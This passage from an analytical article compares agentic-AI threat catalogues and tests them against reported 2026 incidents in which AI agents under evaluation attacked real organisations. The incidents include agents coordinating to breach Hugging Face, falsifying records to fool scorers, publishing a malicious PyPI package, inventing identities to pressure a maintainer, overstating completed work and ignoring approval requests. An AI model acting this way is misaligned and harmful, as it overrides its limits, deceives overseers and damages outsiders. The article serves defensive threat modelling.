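Sotiropoulos has no category for a dishonest clerk, but human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) covers a clerk who is deceived. In one example, a poisoned memory entry influences the policy checks on a supplier payment. An assistant assures a finance employee that the payment has passed those checks, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment.

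The table compares where the catalogues put the four cases.

| Catalogue | Sorts threats by | Rogue agent | Dishonest clerk | Planted tool | €8,400 fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's threat list | Features of the agent system | T13, also T3, T7 and T9 | No entry | T17, or T16 for its description | T6, T8, T9, T12 and T13 |
| MAESTRO | Part of the system | Layer 7, or cross-layer | No entry | Layer 3, also cross-layer | Layers 2, 5 and 7 |
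| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's aim at each stage | Only if an attacker is involved | No entry as an insider; her access is the starting point | Initial access | Several techniques |
| Microsoft's failure modes | Security or safety, new or existing | Security or safety, depending on the cause | No entry | Malicious functions | Agent compromise and impersonation |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Importance | ASI10 | No entry | ASI04 | ASI01, ASI07 and ASI10 |

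### New names for the same overlaps

The Top 10 removes one overlap. Sotiropoulos describes ASI07 as covering messages that attackers can spoof, alter or replay, so a forged message with a false account number no longer needs separate entries for spoofing and tampering. Snyk's *Insecure Inter-Agent Communication* also includes intercepting and blocking messages, so a single entry can cover four of the six STRIDE categories. The grouping is practical because a signature protects a message against both forgery and alteration.

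But the entry for insecure communication (ASI07) now overlaps with the one for rogue agents (ASI10). When the intake agent forges a message from the orchestrator, the weak check on senders falls under ASI07 and the forgery under ASI10. ASI07 may apply even if the agent uses its own name and signs its message, because the release candidate's definition includes a failure to check what messages mean as well as who sent them.

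The release candidate separately defines rogue agents, describing them as "autonomous insider threats", and Snyk's lesson on rogue agents uses similar language. The phrase fits an agent that misuses access the company gave it. But it makes "insider" part of the definition of a rogue agent, while the list still leaves out the clerk, who is an insider in the ordinary sense.

A planted tool could produce an ASI04 entry followed by an ASI07 entry, an ASI10 entry or both. Hidden code inside the orchestrator can send false messages to the other agents, which looks like insecure communication (ASI07). An instruction in the tax tool's description can turn the payments agent rogue (ASI10).

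A defender of the Top 10 could reply that none of this matters, because OWASP uses the list to set priorities and doesn't claim that its categories are exclusive. OWASP calls it a "clear starting point", and Sotiropoulos says one of its goals is to focus on the most important risks. In its longer list, OWASP also acknowledges that misaligned behaviour and cascading hallucinations partly overlap.

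The reply is fair. Listing both insecure messages and rogue agents helps a team decide what to examine first, even if one attack involves both, and removing one to make the categories neater would make the list less useful.

The overlap becomes a problem when people use the entries to count incidents. As with the database that Replit's agent deleted, OWASP has classified an attack on Amazon's coding assistant Q in two ways. An attacker inserted a destructive prompt into Q's code, and Amazon unknowingly published it. The threat list gives this as an example of a supply-chain attack, while the Top 10's announcement places it under tool misuse. Two companies with identical incidents could therefore report different totals if they followed different OWASP documents.

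OWASP released both documents in December 2025 and, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, had synchronised them. The different placements may both be correct, because one records how the Amazon prompt got in, through the supply chain, and the other records how it would have done its damage, through the assistant's tools. A company can avoid the problem by recording both facts for every incident.

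### Threats missing from OWASP's guide

In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared 17 proposed classes of threat with OWASP's guide for multi-agent systems to find gaps in the guide. They judged that the guide left out ten of them and partly covered the other seven.

Many of the ten involve agents that fail together without an attacker. In "reasoning collapse", a planning agent gives vague instructions and another agent tries actions that make no sense. In "delegation pressure", a planning agent overrides the objections of the agent that checks its work. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also list a danger created by a defence, in which a filter that cleans messages removes context the receiving agent needs. For example, if the purchasing company stripped everything resembling an instruction from its invoices, it might lose a supplier's genuine request to delay payment until the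 goods arrive.

Four of the seven partly covered classes involve rogue agents, insiders or supply chains. OWASP still listed the guide as version 1.0 in November 2026, so any response to the comparison has to be in its threat list or its Top 10, which it updated or published later.

Emergent insider threats arise when agents have conflicting goals and start to attack each other. One agent might use a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety rules) on the agent that checks its work. The Top 10 describes a similar threat, "autonomous insider threats" that deviate from their goals and collude. Sotiropoulos attributes the deviation to repeated injections, behavioural drift or compromised components. These causes do not include conflicts between the goals a company gives different agents, which the company could remove by changing the goals.

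Multi-agent backdoors are hidden abilities in a model's weights that let agents built on the same model coordinate secretly. OWASP's entry for rogue agents now includes a related threat, "infectious backdoors", in which one compromised agent passes harmful logic to others through its output. The two need different defences. Checking messages may stop an infection, but it would be less useful against agents that coordinate through coded messages designed to look ordinary. Using models from different developers might help more in that case.

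Social engineering of software maintainers is the class of harm that OWASP covers least. Its supply-chain entry recommends signatures, component inventories, strong authentication and peer review, but does not mention people who pressure or deceive a maintainer. Jia Tan, who inserted the xz back door, would have passed an authentication check because the project had made him a co-maintainer. Peer review might have caught the back door if the project had had enough independent reviewers.

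Misuse of trust between legitimate agents includes an agent overstating its success to protect its performance score, as the intake agent would if it claimed to have matched 50 invoices after checking only 30. OWASP's threat list recommends checks for deceptive behaviour and suggests giving agents trust scores that fall after repeated failed checks. Such a score would not help if the orchestrator accepted the intake agent's claim without looking at the log. The Top 10's entry on trust covers people's trust in agents, not agents' trust in each other.

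OWASP has therefore moved closer to some of these proposals, though the similar wording does not show that it took them from Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt. Its current threat list includes inherited roles under privilege compromise and has a separate entry for false information that spreads from agent to agent. Their criticisms that OWASP did not address inherited roles and treated hallucinations as isolated events do not apply to this list.

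The "partly covered" label is also hard to interpret. For misuse of trust, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt name the OWASP entries that provide partial coverage. For the other three classes, they explain only what OWASP leaves out, so a reader cannot tell what it does cover.

Their own categories also overlap. If the records agent skips its phone calls to suppliers to meet its one-day target, it puts the target ahead of its real task, which they call metric overfitting. By marking the changes as confirmed, it also misleads the payments agent, which is misuse of trust. A modeller might reasonably call this behaviour an emergent insider threat too. The new classes are still useful, because a team that reads them may think of the skipped calls for the first time.

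### A score for sixteen frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks on their coverage of 193 threats in nine categories, using a three-point scale for each threat. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest, with 65.3%. It also led on design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office led on the development and operation of systems.

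Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category. If 65.3% were the share of all threats that OWASP covers, it would contradict this, because OWASP would have to cover at least 65.3% of the threats in at least one category to reach that overall share.

The likely explanation is that 65.3% is an average mark divided by the maximum of 3. The average would then be 0.653 × 3 = 1.96, just below the 2 that Nguyen and colleagues set as the minimum they would expect. On a scale from 1 to 3, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%. Measuring from the bottom of the scale gives a better idea of coverage:

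(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.48

On this reading, OWASP's score is 48% of the way from no coverage to full coverage, which fits the claim about majorities. The lowest-scoring category, non-determinism (agents responding differently to the same input), averages 1.231 across all the frameworks, or 12% of the way up the scale.

The way the threats were chosen raises further doubts. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a technical description of agent systems in 86 chapters, then had a generative AI model look for threats in each part. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an agentic-AI certificate from the chip company Nvidia did the first review, removing or revising threats that were redundant, wrong or out of scope.

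The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including in several NIST publications. This was a reasonable way to focus on multi-agent systems, but it makes low scores more likely, because a framework gets no credit for covering well-known threats that the test leaves out. The scores therefore indicate how well the frameworks cover this particular set of threats, not how well they would protect a company.

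Some of the 193 threats closely resemble each other. One describes tools that run unseen behind several kinds of screen, including inline suggestions (proposed text or code that a user can accept with a keystroke), and another describes the same problem for inline suggestions alone. A framework that overlooks this problem therefore loses marks twice. The team also scored the frameworks itself, and people may disagree about whether a general recommendation covers a specific threat. OWASP's first place is plausible because its lists are about agents, but the study is weak evidence for the size of its lead.

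The individual threats are more useful than the scores. One is an approval screen that shows a simple summary, such as "Update customer record", and hides what several agents will do once it is approved. A clerk in the purchasing company might approve a change to a supplier's record without realising that it redirects the next payment. Another is a request that goes through automatically if nobody answers in time. A criminal could submit one on a Friday evening, and a two-hour limit would expire long before anyone returned on Monday. If the bank holds the first payment to any new account until two employees release it, the money stays where it is when nobody answers.

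## Testing the classification on real incidents

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during security tests. The tests measured how well AI models could break into computers, and the testers had switched off some of the public versions' safeguards. Nobody designed these incidents to fit a classification, so they test the four-part description of a threat better than the purchasing system can.

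| Incident | Actor | Access | Route | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | About 700 agents under test at OpenAI | A package service inside OpenAI; none at Hugging Face | Other people's credentials, then flaws in Hugging Face's systems | All six, counting the damage inside OpenAI |
| Intrusion into a company's database | Agents under test at Anthropic, in four runs | A test environment; none at the company | An unintended internet connection | Authorisation, confidentiality |
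| Malicious package on PyPI | One agent under test at Anthropic | A test environment; none at the victims | A public registry | Confidentiality, then authentication |
| Malicious change to an open-source project | One agent under test at AISI | Internet access, which AISI granted on purpose | A proposed change, backed by false identities | Integrity, if it had worked |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

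Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents OpenAI was testing broke into the platform. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), working on behalf of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

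Each agent had to find a way to attack a test program, working alone in an isolated environment. There were 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these unsolved tasks began leaving messages for one another in a service that supplied their software packages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were unsolved ones. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

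About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used credentials that the platform's users had left exposed on the internet, then exploited flaws in its systems. They ran commands on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because they already knew how to produce the answers and feared that the scorer would notice the cheating. The disagreement affects the remedy but none of the four parts of the description. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive.

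Accounts of what the agents understood also differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have considered their behaviour cheating. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway. The agents were rogue under the behavioural definition either way, because nobody had assigned them to attack another company.

### Insiders to one company, outsiders to another

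OpenAI had given the agents access to the package service, so they were insiders there. When they used the service to leave messages, they misused legitimate access, as the finance clerk does when she approves a false invoice. Hugging Face had given them no access and had issued the credentials to other people, so the agents remained outsiders there even after they had administrator-level access.

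"Insider" therefore describes an actor's relation to one particular system, and a threat model should always name that system.

| System | What its operator had given the agents | Agents' relation to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research environment | Access to a shared package service | Insiders |
| Hugging Face | Nothing | Outsiders using its users' credentials |
| Another company's application, on the cloud provider Modal | Nothing | Outsiders; the application required no login |
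| Organisations that download from Hugging Face | Nothing | Outsiders who had reached a supplier |

The agents became insiders at Hugging Face under James P. Anderson Co.'s broader definition as soon as they used a stolen credential. The narrower definition is more useful for choosing a control, because Hugging Face could simply cancel the credentials, whereas OpenAI's agents needed software packages for their work.

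The last row matters to anyone who relies on Hugging Face. The agents changed one of its private code repositories and proposed merging the change, but it never reached a release. No customer adopted a harmful component, so this was not a supply-chain insertion against them. Customers should still include that possibility in their threat models, because the agents had reached the supplier's code.

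An agent inside OpenAI put its own container image into an internal store under the name of a trusted image, in an attempt to get a test machine to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. The act was an insider action, because the agent had legitimate access to the store, and also a supply-chain insertion, because the test machines trusted what came from the store.

### All six STRIDE categories in one incident

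| Category | What the agents did | Whose system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Used credentials that belonged to other people | Hugging Face |
| Tampering | Replaced a trusted image and changed a private repository | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Repudiation | Left false records of some of their actions | OpenAI |
| Information disclosure | Copied private code and data | Hugging Face |
| Denial of service | Overloaded the package service, which failed on 4 July | OpenAI |
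| Elevation of privilege | Gained administrator access | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

The denial of service happened a week before the breach and was probably an accident, but Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat covers accidents.

The repudiation row is the least certain. Wijk and colleagues found false records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all from small trials, and the records seemed intended to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. This may refer only to training, but if it also covers the July tests, the two reports conflict. A classification based only on OpenAI's report might leave repudiation out.

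In OWASP's Top 10, the breach belongs under rogue agents (ASI10) and identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), and the substituted image belongs under supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04). The message board is harder to classify. It might fall under insecure communication between agents (ASI07), because the attack spread through messages, but one could object that the messages were genuine and that signing them would only have helped the agents trust one another. The danger was that the agents could communicate at all. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

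### What OpenAI could have listed beforehand

OpenAI designed its controls to prevent uncontrolled internet traffic, connections to forbidden destinations and poor records of a model's network activity, but it seems to have overlooked that agents could use a shared service to reach one another. A diagram that showed the package service only as a source of software would have left this out. If the diagram had also shown that agents could write to the service, the service would have resembled the purchasing system's shared memory, and a check for tampering might have led the team to the message board.

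This is easier to see after the incident. One investigator titled her account of it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A careful team might have listed two agents exchanging notes as a threat without imagining that 700 agents would attack another company.

The argument that the warning signs were clear only in hindsight is weaker for the weeks just before the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signals. OpenAI's report gives the dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test but advised that the testing did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that someone had gained administrator access to the package service. OpenAI repaired the flaws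 it knew about and resumed testing two days later.

OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages. This is some evidence that poor categories delay a response, although a company explaining its own failure has a reason to blame the categories. A behavioural rule would have avoided this difficulty by requiring the test to stop whenever agents communicated without permission, before anyone worked out why. OpenAI has since moved towards such a rule. Its staff should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

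The access column points to separating the agents from one another. Separate credentials would not have been enough, because the agents also shared a service. OpenAI removed their shared credential on 5 and 6 July, but they still had access to the service and had a new message board there by 8 July. The company later removed the service from that environment. For Hugging Face, the route points to finding and cancelling exposed credentials, and to isolating the servers that process users' files.

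The test conditions limit how far these findings generalize. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products.

The independent investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of its free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that this method would fail if the models were conspiring. The message count comes from a copy of the board, so it is firmer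 evidence than the account of the agents' motives.

### Anthropic's agents and three real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, agents broke into the systems of three real organisations. The agents were taking part in capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional network and find hidden information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

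| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target, taking credentials and reaching several hundred rows of data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which ran on 15 systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
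| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Whether these agents were rogue depends on how one reads their assignment. By its wording, they arguably did their job, because Anthropic had told them to attack and set no limit on where they could look for the hidden information. But Anthropic had no right to enter these organisations' systems, so it could not authorise an agent to do so. On this second reading, the agents exceeded their authority with the first intrusion, even while they believed everything was fictional. A threat model should use this reading because the victims had no say in the instructions.

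Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the research model's behaviour better than that of Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it had recognised a real system. Anthropic suggests that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the agents off the internet. Such instructions would help with either kind of failure, but a check of the network connection would not depend on the agent following them.

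In the PyPI incident, the agent itself inserted the harmful component. Instructions inside the fictional network told employees to install a package that did not exist, so the agent published one under that name. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the agent, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

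Readers could reasonably disagree about whether this was a supply-chain insertion. The security company ran the package in its normal work, which seems to meet the adoption test, but it did so to check the package for malware, not to use it in its own software. The usual advice for insertions, a three-day delay, would have protected an ordinary user because PyPI removed the package after about an hour. It would not have suited the company, whose malware scanner has to examine new packages quickly. The company needed to run them where they could not reach any credentials.

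Under STRIDE, stealing the credentials was information disclosure and using them later was spoofing. Publishing the package is harder to classify because the agent altered no existing package. The choice of OWASP entry depends on whose system the modeller is describing. For Anthropic, rogue agents (ASI10) is the natural choice if its agents exceeded their authority. For the security company, agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) fits only loosely, because its scanner may not have been an AI agent.

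Anthropic could have listed two easily checked threats beforehand: a test environment with a working internet connection, and a fictional company that shares its name with a real one. Yet applying STRIDE element by element might have missed both. Real companies would appear on the test's diagram as external entities, if at all, and STRIDE's element table checks external entities only for spoofing and repudiation. Neither check covers harm that the system might do to outsiders. Anthropic draws a similar lesson, that agents can be dangerous even in an environment that contains nothing sensitive. STPA-Sec would suit this problem better, provided that the team counted harm to outsiders among the losses to avoid.

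Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate does not show that agents rarely attack real targets within their reach, because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a working connection. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so a count based on victims' reports would have missed them.

### False identities in AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

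Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a rough guide at best. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The most serious attempt targeted an open-source project. An agent researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change that contained malicious code, and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The plan resembled the one that made Jia Tan a co-maintainer of xz Utils, but it took days instead of years, and the agent never gained the right to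 publish.

Modellers could disagree about how to classify the false identities under STRIDE. One would call them spoofing because the agent passed as other people. Another could object that these people did not exist, so the agent impersonated nobody. The malicious change is also hard to classify. If the maintainer had accepted it, the code would have entered the project with permission, so it would count as tampering only if permission obtained by deceit is invalid. The edited activity fits more easily under repudiation.

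OWASP's entry for rogue agents (ASI10) fits the agent's conduct. Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) fits the maintainer's position less well, because it covers people's trust in AI agents, and this agent was trying to convince the maintainer that several people supported the change. For users of the project, the threat was a supply-chain insertion.

The agents' authority is clearer here than in Anthropic's tests. According to OpenAI's account of AISI's tests, the prompt identified the simulated networks that agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions.

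AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real. It can apply its term "unsanctioned behavior" without knowing this, because the term requires only a record of what the agents had permission to do. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. That name is memorable, but it implies that the cause was an agent taking its goal too literally.

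The hindsight objection is weaker here because Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt had warned of AI-assisted social engineering of maintainers almost a year earlier. AISI also knew that internet access carried a risk. It had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

The defence suited to this route is careful review of proposed changes, which stopped the code. Stronger login checks would not have helped, because the agent did not need to break into anyone's account. AISI warns that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and the margin was narrow. A project could rely less on one alert person by requiring a second maintainer to approve changes from newcomers. AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each test and is adding monitoring that can block actions while a test runs.

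### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

AISI later measured similar behaviour in a full simulation, where an attack could not reach real people. According to The Next Web (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers (filters against misuse) switched off. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

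*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security vendor Socket, reports further details of outside tests from OpenAI's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Astra created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without a person's approval. Software outside the agent should hold such actions until a person responds, as the purchasing company's bank could do with first payments to new accounts.

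OpenAI nevertheless claims that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its system card reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show.

Both findings could be right. Ordinary coding tasks give an agent fewer reasons to attack a supplier than a hacking test does. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so the more skilful model would score higher even if both models attempted such attacks equally often.

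Even at Sol's lower rate of 6.3%, an organisation that carries out ten independent runs has a 48% chance of at least one completed attack. At 29.2%, the chance rises to 97%. Real maintainers may be harder to fool than simulated ones, so fewer attacks might succeed on the live internet. The organisation would still be exposing strangers to the attempts, which is a reason to restrict internet access whichever model it tests.
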